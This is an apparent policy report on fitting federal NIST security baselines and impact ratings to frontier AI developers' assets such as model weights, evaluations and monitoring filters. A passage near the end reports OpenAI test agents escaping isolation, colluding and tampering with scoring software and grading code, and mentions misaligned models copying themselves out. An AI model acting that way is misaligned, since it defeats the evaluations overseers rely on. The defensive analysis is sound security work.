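| AU-2, event logging | Records the events that an agency chooses | Agencies can cut duplicate and low-risk records that slow the machine |
| IA-11, re-authentication | Makes people prove who they are again | Normal for administrators, but often switched off for users with long-running jobs |
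| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Protects data as it moves | Still applies to outside connections, but private networks may replace encryption inside the machine |

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones (access, management, computing and data storage) and set different rules for each. For example, only administrators can enter the management zone, while users can reach the computing nodes that the scheduling software assigns them. Setting rules by zone restores some of the detail lost when a system is given a single impact level, although all four zones still start from the same baseline.

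The draft uses the moderate baseline because it suits a wide range of supercomputers. Operators can add more protection where they need it. Guo and colleagues say that securing these machines is essential for safeguarding AI models, but they did not choose the baseline by estimating how much harm a stolen model could do.

### NIST's five use cases for AI

NIST began its AI overlays with a concept paper in August 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, because a presidential order had told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

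- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The project covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST names model weights and training data among the components it wants to protect. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

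So far, NIST has detailed controls for only one use case, predictive AI, in an outline for a January workshop (NIST, 2026). NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October, the project page still listed the January outline as the newest draft.

### A moderate rating by assumption

To build the predictive AI overlay, NIST starts from its own list of known attacks on AI and looks for controls that would counter them. It then marks the controls an organization should already have and adapts the selection to two examples, a company that uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and an employer that uses AI to screen résumés.

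In the outline, NIST assumes that an organization's AI system is moderate-impact and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline of controls. NIST does this without considering the model's capabilities or rating the system's information, although that rating normally determines the baseline.

The assumption is reasonable for many of the organizations NIST has in mind. An employer that loses a résumé-screening model could suffer serious harm, but probably not a catastrophe. The assumption fits the maintenance example less well, because some operators would use the same kind of AI on equipment like the power plant in FIPS 199, whose control system is high-impact. A federal agency would still have to rate its own system and couldn't use the outline to justify a lower baseline. NIST says in a footnote that it intends to revisit the assumption, and it asked reviewers for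 alternatives.

NIST wrote detailed examples for 11 controls, six of which are outside the moderate baseline. It added discussion to each control but left the requirements unchanged. It also suggested a value for one blank, which would have organizations scan for vulnerabilities after any significant change to a model. For least privilege, NIST explains that the limits on access should cover AI agents and training software as well as people. An organization could adopt these examples without learning a new set of rules, but it would have to decide how strictly to apply most of them.

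One of the six additions is SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and test whether its defenses work. NIST applies it once a model is deployed but not before, reasoning that a leak during training may do less harm and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. This would be a poor assumption for a frontier developer, which saves checkpoints throughout training. A thief who took one near the end would have most of the finished model's capabilities.

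NIST may treat training differently in its overlay for AI developers. NIST says the overlay would match controls in the catalog to two other NIST documents, one on secure development practices for generative AI and a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. This overlay would be a natural place to connect security with capability, since misuse depends heavily on what a model can do, but NIST's description of the use case does not mention such a connection.

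### What NIST says about AI data centers

NIST has also begun to study the data centers where companies train and run AI models. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST published in July as SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare these data centers with supercomputers and look for gaps in NIST's existing guidance. The draft analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, but it doesn't select a baseline or list controls.

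Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on the supercomputer overlay when they write guidelines for AI data centers. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline, so the guidelines would too, unless they choose a different one. The moderate baseline doesn't address advanced persistent threats, but they expect AI data centers to face industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers.

They arrange the threats by subject, but many of them can be sorted by security objective.

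| Objective | Problems in AI data centers | Responses that Guo and Tomlinson discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Insiders can move large amounts of data quickly; outsiders can imitate a model by collecting its answers; shared chips may retain another customer's data | Log requests and answers; limit the rate at which data leaves high-security sites; keep data encrypted and isolated while chips process it |
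| Integrity | Attackers can poison training data or alter low-level software; defective chips can give wrong results without any warning | Verify software before it runs; check hardware for defects; have a person approve a model before it goes into service |
| Availability | Hardware fails daily or even hourly; one failure can stop a training run that lasts weeks; attackers can send requests that use up computing power | Add spare hardware; save progress regularly; repeat only the lost part of a calculation |

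Measures that protect availability can weaken confidentiality. Saving checkpoints lets a developer resume a long training run after a failure, but each checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal.

Guo and Tomlinson say it is "of great importance" to categorize the security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and AI models. Doing so would be a step toward rating a developer's assets, including model weights, by the federal method, but they don't propose any ratings. They also say that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own. In their draft, they leave the buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to other work.

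*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards, finds similar gaps but recommends a different starting point. It proposes an overlay on the high baseline for data centers that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It argues that these sites concentrate unusually valuable assets and attract capable state attackers. It also finds that existing standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and that the high-speed connections between AI chips lack the points where security software would normally inspect traffic.

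The high baseline would be a more cautious choice for a frontier developer, but the overlay would still have to add SC-7(10) and dual authorization because no NIST baseline includes them.

### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the other overlay, starts from the attacker. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. It uses RAND's OC5 attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion.

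Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families. It covers only measures that a developer must start planning years in advance, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Its main example is a company close to fully automating AI research.

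The standard is therefore far from complete. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. For ten of the 43 controls, they mainly advise applying NIST's supply chain guidance. They name confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives, but include no controls from the contingency planning family, where NIST puts most of the controls that serve only availability. They may have left these out because a developer can prepare backup plans faster than it can construct a building.

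### Why the task force chose an overlay

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing the standard as an overlay, a set of changes to NIST's catalog. High-security organizations already rely on the catalog, companies that use it will find an overlay easier to adopt, and an overlay separates what is new for SL5 from what is already standard. The document prints NIST's wording for each control before adding its own instructions, so readers can see what the task force contributed.

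The overlay solves a problem with RAND's benchmarks, which mix entire federal standards with measures written specifically for AI. A developer that already follows NIST's catalog can use the overlay to identify the extra work. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

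The task force hasn't yet connected the overlay to a complete baseline. It plans to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. Those requirements draw on FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, and later versions of the SL5 standard will map the connections.

That mapping will take some work because the documents it relies on have changed. The SL5 standard cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, but CNSS issued new tables in 2022. FedRAMP has since dropped its "High" label. Version 0.1 of the standard also doesn't assign the three separate ratings that CNSSI 1253 requires. If the task force rated all three high, it would lose the benefit of rating them separately.

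### Three controls in detail

The SL5 standard is an overlay that keeps NIST's requirements and makes them stricter or more specific. For SC-7(10), for example, Thiergart and colleagues would keep the model weights in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, where hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if an intruder avoids every alarm.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to set the limit according to the size of the model and the time a theft would take. If W is the model's size, s the smallest fraction of it that would be useful to a thief, and T the minimum time that a theft should take, the limit b has to satisfy

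b ≤ sW / T

RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy of a model is a tenth of the model's size. If a model takes up one terabyte and the developer wants a theft to take at least ten years, the limit on all traffic leaving the enclave would be about 320 bytes a second. A model ten times as large would allow ten times as much traffic. The task force doesn't recommend a figure and lists the right limit as an open question.

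A developer could save capacity by doing more of its work inside the enclave, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the data the developer needs to send out. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft already links distant data centers for that purpose.

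Under NIST's dual authorization control, AC-3(2), the organization chooses which actions need a second person's approval. The task force tells developers to focus on operations involving the protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels. Developers can enforce dual authorization by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

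The task force considers the two-approval requirement particularly important because private companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can. Vetting may even need to involve the government. The developer still decides which actions need two approvals, so two companies could follow the overlay but protect their weights differently.

On SC-8(1), encryption in transit, the task force takes the opposite approach to NIST's supercomputer overlay. In the overlay, Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not be feasible, and suggest using private networks instead. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips inside an enclave to encrypt everything they send to one another, because a spy with physical access could otherwise read it from the connections.

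Both choices make sense for their purposes. Many supercomputers serve researchers who need speed more than protection from a foreign intelligence service, and encryption could slow their work. A frontier developer using similar equipment might have to choose between the two overlays, and the control doesn't specify which one suits a particular model.

Some of the hardware that SL5 needs doesn't exist yet. The task force wants AI chips to block access to their memory even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. It reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Developers have to ask for such features while manufacturers are still designing the chips, which is why the task force started with measures that take a long time to put in place.

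### Where the catalog fits less well

The catalog lacks controls for some of the dangers that AI creates, so the task force broadens some existing ones. For example, it treats poisoned training data as malicious code and applies the control that covers computer viruses. Any data from outside must stay in an isolated area until it passes screening.

The comparison with viruses is imperfect because nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and tell developers to invest in detection research. Borrowing a federal control makes data poisoning part of the company's security program, but a developer could follow the control fully and still train its model on poisoned data.

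The task force counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider if it tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. Many defenses against spies would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 includes none designed specifically for it.

### Buildings for theft or for sabotage

The catalog also has no direct equivalent for SL5's building construction requirements. The task force puts these in a separate section based on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold especially sensitive information. The protected areas, called Red Zones, need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, alarms, soundproofing, and shielding to stop electronic equipment from leaking information through its radio signals. They can't have windows unless safety codes require them.

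Developers wouldn't have to follow all of ICD 705. Which parts apply depends on whether a developer mainly wants to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys, or also wants to guard against sabotage, dangerous behavior by the models, and theft of research ideas.

This is partly a choice between security objectives. A developer worried only about stolen weights needs to protect confidentiality, while one worried about sabotage also needs to protect integrity and availability. It is also a choice between assets. Soundproof walls would do little to protect a file of weights but could keep someone from overhearing an important idea.

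The task force doesn't specify which building requirements belong to which choice. Specifying this would bring the standard closer to CNSSI 1253, in which each objective has its own set of controls. It would also save money if a developer could leave out construction that serves only a threat it has decided not to cover. The developer has to decide early, since shielding would be much harder to add to a finished data center than to include in the plans.

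The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building, whereas government officials certify rooms that hold classified information. The task force lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### The missing rule from capability to baseline

NIST and the task force have shown that the federal catalog can describe very different levels of security for AI. They use the same numbered controls for a résumé-screening tool and for a model that might automate AI research. But each overlay starts from a baseline that depends on earlier decisions.

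| Document | Starting baseline | Reason for the starting point | Role of a model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline for predictive AI | Moderate | An assumption that NIST may revise | None |
| NIST's supercomputer overlay | Moderate | Suits a wide range of machines | None |
| *Data Center Security Standards for AI* | High | Very valuable assets and capable attackers | Greater capability increases the threat, but no threshold sets the baseline |
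| SL5 standard | Impact Level 6, once the mapping is done | Defense against the most capable states | The developer's own threshold decides which models need SL5 |

The SL5 standard comes closest to a rule. It applies to "covered models", meaning models that pass a capability threshold the developer has chosen for SL5 protection. The task force doesn't say what the threshold should be. It gives automated AI research as an example but doesn't require developers to use it. Google DeepMind recommends only SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, so it could adopt the standard and never apply it to such a model.

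NIST's AI overlay outline is for ordinary organizations with moderate-impact systems, while the SL5 standard is for defending against the strongest attackers in the world. Most frontier developers are in between, at roughly SL3, but neither NIST nor the task force has written an overlay for SL3 or SL4.

A rule linking capability to a baseline would have to identify the harm a model could do if someone stole or altered it, and the attackers likely to try. The Defense Department may have to make some of these judgments for its contractors under section 1513. Until someone makes them more generally, a developer whose model crosses a threshold can record its security measures in an overlay but must choose the starting baseline itself.

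## A frontier developer's assets rated by the federal method

Imagine a frontier developer that uses the federal method to rate everything it needs to protect. It has six kinds of assets:

- model weights, including the checkpoints it saves during training
- algorithmic insights
- training data and code
- monitoring and evaluation systems, which screen requests for misuse and test what a model can do
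- the customer conversations it stores
- the public service, meaning the website and other software through which customers reach a model

The developer builds three models, one after another. The "basic model" is below every capability threshold. The "weapons model" can help novices build biological weapons. The "research model" can do that and also automate AI research.

The ratings below are illustrative. They apply the definitions in FIPS 199 to an imaginary company, and another assessor could reasonably choose differently.

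RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organizations that build or use AI, covers many of the same assets. It recommends controls for each stage of an AI system's life but doesn't rate the assets by security objective. Weights and insights have separate entries because they need different defenses. RAND gives insights their own scale for the same reason.

### The ratings

As in CNSS's system, the letters give the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order.

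| Asset | Basic model | Weapons model | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | M-M-L | H-H-L | H-H-M |
| Algorithmic insights | M-L-L | M-L-L | H-M-L |
| Training data and code | M-M-L | M-H-L | H-H-M |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | L-M-M | M-H-H | M-H-H |
| Customer conversations | M-L-L | M-L-L | M-L-L |
| Public service | L-M-M | L-M-M | L-M-M |
| Highest rating for each objective | M-M-M | H-H-H | H-H-H |
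| Impact level of the whole developer | Moderate | High | High |

For the basic model, no single loss is likely to kill anyone or stop the company from operating. If a rival stole the weights, the developer would lose much of the value of an expensive training run, but a company with billions of dollars in revenue could absorb the loss. Tampering with the weights could give many customers bad answers. The permanent loss of every copy also counts under integrity, which includes destruction. Availability covers only a temporary loss of access to the stored weights, which would delay some work.

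The insights are rated moderate for confidentiality because they are trade secrets, which NIST usually rates at least moderate. The training code contains trade secrets too, and tampering with the data could put the same flaw into several later models. If monitoring failed, the developer might miss ordinary misuse such as fraud.

Customers discuss their health, legal problems and work with a chatbot, so a leak of their conversations could do them significant harm. The public service is rated low for confidentiality because the conversations and weights that pass through it are rated separately. It is rated moderate for availability because most outages are short, although one that lasted weeks would stop a primary function of the company. These ratings apply only if nobody depends on the service for safety. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, warns that adversaries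 may want to sabotage AI systems that support the military, industry or critical infrastructure, and a developer with such customers might have to rate the service high.

The moderate integrity rating for evaluation systems assumes that the developer knows the model is below every threshold, but the developer learns this from the evaluations. If someone tampered with the tests, a dangerous model could pass as a harmless one. A developer testing a new model would be wise to rate the tests for the most dangerous result they might find. The developer would then have a high-impact system as soon as testing began, before it knew whether the model had crossed a threshold.

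### What changes for the weapons model

Six of the 18 ratings rise when the model can help novices build biological weapons, and five of the six rise to high.

The weights rate high for confidentiality because a thief could train away the model's refusals and share the result, which could lead to deaths. They also rate high for integrity because an intruder could remove the refusals from the developer's own copy, and ordinary customers might then get help that the model used to refuse. The developer's filters might still block that help, but the federal method rates the harm without counting such safeguards.

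For training data and code, only the integrity rating rises, because an intruder could alter the data so that the next version of the model never learns to refuse certain requests.

All three ratings for monitoring and evaluation go up. Integrity is high because an intruder could change a filter to ignore questions about pathogens. Availability is high because nobody would be screening requests if the filter stopped while the model kept running. The developer could make the service shut down whenever monitoring fails, so that users would face an outage instead of an unscreened model. This is a good safeguard, but it doesn't lower the rating. Confidentiality rises only to moderate because someone who knew how the filters worked would find them easier to evade, but would still have to find a prompt that got past them.

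The insights keep their ratings because they would mainly help a group that could train a frontier model itself, which a novice can't do.

### What changes for the research model

Five ratings rise when the model can automate AI research. Two of them reach high, and both are for confidentiality.

One is for the insights, which a thief with enough computing power could use to build its own research models that lack the developer's safeguards. Automated research would probably also produce ideas faster, so there would be more to steal. The other is for training data and code, because the code contains working versions of the insights.

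The integrity rating of the insights rises from low to moderate. When people do the research, a colleague may notice that someone has altered a result, but models that do most of the work might build on it before a person sees it.

The availability rating for the weights, training data and code also rises to moderate. The company's research now depends on them, so an outage would slow that research significantly. The rating would be high if the company no longer had enough staff to continue without the model.

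The weights were already rated high for confidentiality and integrity, so those ratings stay the same even though the potential harm has grown. A thief could now use the model to develop more powerful ones, and an intruder could make it plant hidden flaws in its successors.

### The ceiling of the three-step scale

If the developer treats itself as one system and applies the high-water mark, it is moderate-impact with the basic model and high-impact with either of the other two. The first dangerous capability raises the impact level to high, which is the top level, so further capabilities can't raise it.

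Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights of a model like the weapons model, and Security Level 4 for one that fully automates AI research. Both are "high" under the federal method, so a developer relying on that rating alone would not know to strengthen its security for the second.

Keeping three ratings for the whole company doesn't solve this problem. The weights make confidentiality high, the monitoring systems make availability high, and integrity is high for both. The company is therefore H-H-H with either model, so CNSS's tables would give it the same controls.

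The developer also has to keep the ratings for each asset. Of the 18 ratings for each model, none is high for the basic model, five are high for the weapons model, and seven are high for the research model. The two new high ratings are for insights and training code, which someone concerned only with weights might overlook. But the confidentiality of the weights, the main subject of Google's levels, is rated high for both the weapons model and the research model, so the separate ratings show which assets need more protection but not how much more the weights need.

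Adding a fourth level might not help much. The developer could create an "extreme" level for losses that could kill thousands of people, a figure OpenAI uses in its definition of severe harm. But stolen weights from the weapons model might already reach that level, since a biological weapon could kill that many, and the weapons and research models would then share a rating again. Google separates the two capabilities partly by who is likely to steal the model and how well society could defend itself, and a finer scale of harm would not measure either factor.

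### Tailoring each asset's controls

The separate ratings are more useful than the overall rating for choosing controls. The weapons model's weights are rated high for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. The high-water mark puts them in the high baseline, but the developer can use NIST's tailoring rule to remove controls that serve only availability.

NIST lists 31 contingency planning controls and enhancements as serving only availability. The high baseline includes 27 of them, and the low baseline includes none. The developer could therefore consider removing all 27 from the system that stores the weights, if it meets the tailoring rule's other conditions.

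For the research model, the availability of the weights is rated moderate. The developer would have to restore the 15 of the 27 items that are in the moderate baseline, but could still leave out the 12 that are only in the high baseline.

The table below compares the stored weights with the monitoring systems, whose availability is high for both models.

| Control | Stored weights, weapons model | Stored weights, research model | Monitoring, both models |
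|---|---|---|---|
| CP-6, a second storage site | Can remove | Keep | Keep |
| CP-7, a second processing site | Can remove | Keep | Keep |
| CP-7(4), keeping that site ready for use | Can remove | Can remove | Keep |
| CP-10(4), restoring the system within a set time | Can remove | Can remove | Keep |
| CP-9, backups | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| CP-9(8), protecting backups with cryptography | Keep | Keep | Keep |
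| CM-5(1), automatically enforcing and recording who can make changes | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| AC-6, least privilege | Keep | Keep | Keep |

CP-6, which requires a second storage site, is the clearest argument against applying the high-water mark to weights. The developer is in the high baseline partly because it must keep the weights secret, but a second site adds another copy that could be stolen. Without that site, a fire could destroy the original and its backup together. The developer would have to choose between guarding a second site and risking having to train the model again.

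For monitoring, the developer benefits mainly from the controls it keeps. All 27 contingency items apply, so it has to plan for an attack that tries to disable the filters. OpenAI's High standard and the EU Code of Practice contain little about this kind of planning. Tailoring would remove few controls, because confidentiality is rated moderate and controls that serve only confidentiality can drop no lower than the moderate baseline. One of these, AC-21 on information sharing, is the same in the moderate and high baselines, so lowering it would change nothing.

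The insights in the research model's column, rated H-M-L, fall between these cases. The developer could consider removing the 27 contingency items and CM-5(1) from the system that holds its research documents. CM-5(1) serves only integrity and isn't in the moderate baseline. The developer would keep the basic control, CM-5, which limits who can make changes.

Ratings can also guide which controls the developer adds beyond the baseline. NIST's catalog contains several forms of dual authorization that are in none of the baselines. AC-3(2) can require two people to approve an action such as copying weights, CM-5(4) requires two people for changes to a system, and CP-9(7) requires two for deleting backups. A developer worried about theft would start with AC-3(2), and one worried about tampering with its filters would start with CM-5(4). The developer might want all three for the research model's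 weights. Adding controls for a particular objective also lets the developer strengthen a system that is already high-impact, the top federal rating.

### Drawing boundaries between systems

The developer gets much of the benefit of separate ratings by separating its systems, because the federal method applies the highest rating only within a system's boundary. If the developer put each of its six assets in its own system, a high rating for one would not raise the ratings of the other five.

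| System | What it holds | Weapons model | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Master copies of the weights | H-H-L | H-H-M |
| Training cluster | Training data, code and checkpoints | H-H-L | H-H-M |
| Model servers | Running copies of the weights, which answer customers' requests | H-H-M | H-H-M |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Filters, logs and tests | M-H-H | M-H-H |
| Customer systems | Website, accounts and stored conversations | M-M-M | M-M-M |
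| Research workspace | Documents and messages about research | M-L-L | H-M-L |

With the weapons model, the customer systems and the research workspace remain moderate-impact, so each starts from the smaller moderate baseline. With the research model, the workspace also becomes high-impact, so only the customer systems start from the moderate baseline.

The assets are hard to separate into different systems. The training cluster produces checkpoints, so it needs the same confidentiality rating as the weights, even though the training data alone would be rated moderate for the weapons model. The public service needs a running copy of the weights to answer requests. The developer can keep that copy on the model servers and put the website and customer accounts elsewhere, but the model servers then need both the confidentiality rating of the weights and the availability rating of the service.

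Monitoring is harder to separate. Filters that read only requests and answers can run on their own machines, and evaluators can test a model by sending it questions. But OpenAI's monitoring for Astra inspects the model's internal activity at every token. Such software has to work closely with the running model, so it may have to be inside the same boundary. The model servers would then be H-H-H, and the developer would have little to tailor.

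These boundaries lower a rating only if they work. If an engineer can log in to the weight store from the research workspace, an intruder who takes over the engineer's account may be able to do the same. The workspace would then need the same protection as the weights, even if the diagram showed a boundary between them.

### Tampering with evaluations at OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 test these ratings. In July, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They then attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the software that scored them.

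OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), said five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Changing the settings was a loss of integrity. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide whether a model has reached its High or Critical capability level, so a false result could lead it to choose the wrong safeguards. That risk supports a high integrity rating for evaluation systems, even when nobody has stolen weights. A security level based on resistance to theft would not measure how well the developer could detect such tampering.

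The same series of events affected the other two objectives. Retrieving the grading code was a loss of confidentiality. Earlier in July, according to OpenAI's report, agents had compromised an internal software store called Artifactory and caused an outage, which was a loss of availability. The agents also used Artifactory to communicate and later to escape their isolated environment. A developer might have rated a software store low or moderate because it holds few secrets, but its connections made it much more important. This is a good reason to rate shared infrastructure as highly as the systems that depend on it, as the federal method requires.

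### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a program that lets outsiders look for weaknesses in those systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software from other companies. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents never reached its model weights, source code or customer conversations.

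The breach is a useful test of the boundaries between systems, because a flaw in a sales tool could have exposed the model weights if Anthropic had kept everything in one system. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. That is some evidence that the more important systems were harder to enter. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so its agents may not have tried everything a spy would.

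The boundary was less reassuring for insights. Slack messages about advanced models could contain research ideas, although Cathedral hasn't said how much technical detail its agents saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack. In the example, the research workspace needs high confidentiality once a model can automate AI research. The developer would then have to protect any sales or personnel software with a route into that workspace just as strongly, or close the route. Rating only the weights would not reveal this problem.

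Anthropic switched off the affected business software until its supplier confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). A company can do this when a tool's availability matters little. It could not switch off a dangerous model's filters as easily, because it would also have to stop serving the model.

People disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke some of the program's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the researchers found major problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

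### Whether separate ratings are worth the trouble

Separate ratings require more judgment. The federal method already includes all 18 ratings in the example, but under the high-water mark only the highest one sets the baseline. If the developer rates the availability of its weights too low, the high confidentiality rating still keeps the contingency controls in place. If the developer tailors controls by objective, the same mistake can remove 27 contingency controls.

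Several ratings in the example could easily have been different. If a repressive government obtained its opponents' conversations with a chatbot, it might imprison or kill some of them. An assessor who took this seriously would rate the confidentiality of customer conversations high, which would make the developer high-impact even with the basic model. The confidentiality rating for the weapons model's filters is also debatable, because a leak could help someone get past them.

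A developer also has a reason to rate its assets low, since it pays for the controls and other people may suffer most of the harm. For example, it could rate the availability of its monitoring moderate instead of high. It might then avoid having to keep a second processing site ready for use and to use separate main and backup telecom providers, which are two of the 12 contingency items found only in the high baseline. Few outsiders could tell whether cost had influenced the rating, because it would look like a technical judgment. The high-water mark leaves less room for this, because the developer would have to lower every high rating to escape the high baseline.

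Another objection is that most controls protect several objectives at once. NIST says it does not sort its controls by objective because the objectives depend on one another. It also notes that protection seldom comes from a single control. Secure remote login, for instance, relies on several login controls and an encrypted connection. A developer that removes one control because it seems to serve a single objective could weaken the whole group of controls it works with.

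RAND's lifecycle guide sorts controls into 15 families, and 11 of them, including access control, supply chain security and logging, apply at every stage from design to operation. A developer with six separate systems would therefore do much of the same work for each, though it could share some controls among them. None of the 15 families is mainly about keeping a system running, so a developer that used only this list might overlook the need to keep its monitoring available.

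Tailoring also removes little, since the 27 contingency items are about 7 percent of the high baseline. Some may be expensive, such as a second processing site, but a developer that wants to protect its weights from theft still has to implement nearly everything else.

These objections are stronger against using separate ratings to remove controls than against using them to find gaps. In the example, rating each asset separately draws attention to filters that must keep running, tests that someone could falsify, and research ideas in chat messages. These are easy to miss when the high-water mark combines the ratings into one, and a developer focused on the theft of weights could miss them too.

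A cautious developer could therefore add controls wherever a separate rating calls for them, but keep the high-water mark as its default when deciding which controls to remove. It could make exceptions where a control for a low-rated objective weakens a high-rated one. For example, a second storage site makes model weights more available but harder to keep secret. Someone other than the system's owner could approve each exception. The developer could also set minimum ratings in advance, such as high availability for the filters on any model that crosses a weapons threshold. The owner could raise those ratings but not lower them to save money.

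## Where the federal comparison fails

More impact levels would help a developer distinguish between dangerous models that all rate high on the federal scale. But adding levels wouldn't remove seven differences between AI models and ordinary government systems. Federal agencies already have ways to handle some of these differences, while others need something the federal method lacks.

### Harm and attackers

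A federal impact level measures potential harm, while a RAND security level describes the attacker a system should stop, so a developer can't work out one from the other. A hospital's patient records and a model that automates AI research might both be rated high, but only the model is likely to attract a top-priority operation by a leading state. A foreign intelligence service might also want a trade secret whose loss would hurt only one company. A table that equated "high" with SL4 would therefore be wrong for many assets.

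NIST never meant agencies to use impact levels alone. In FIPS 199, NIST tells them to combine these levels with threat and vulnerability information when they assess risk. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Ross, 2012) explains how to prepare, carry out and maintain such an assessment. An agency that finds an unusual threat can add controls or adopt an overlay written for that threat. It can also do without the baselines, because NIST recognizes an approach in which an organization works out its own security requirements and picks controls to meet them. A developer could start from the threat of a foreign intelligence service and still use the federal catalog, much as the SL5 Task Force did.

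This answers most of the objection, but someone still has to decide which attacker to expect, and neither NIST nor RAND makes that decision for a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably start now on the lowest three levels of protection for research insights, whatever threats they expect. The top two levels would change how a company operates and might need government help. A baseline chosen without a particular attacker in mind therefore makes most sense at the lower levels. At the higher levels, a developer that misjudges the attacker will either waste a great deal of money or leave itself exposed.

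### Authorized use and distillation

A customer can do harm with an AI model without breaching anyone's security. For example, a customer can train another model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation, and its results resemble those of theft.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI models in 2024 to help train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.

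During this process, OpenAI's weights stay on its servers, nobody alters them, and the service keeps running. Confidentiality, integrity and availability all seem intact, yet another developer's model has gained some of the original's abilities. The new model can't gain all of them this way, and its developer still needs advanced computing power. But OpenAI's filters and account checks don't apply to the new model.

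On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but call these campaigns malicious.

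The next day, China's Foreign Ministry urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

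People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The three US agencies call it the core of the six companies' AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of extracted tokens measures the scale of the activity, not how much it improved the Chinese models. But even a modest benefit could matter. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that researchers at military institutions trained defense systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

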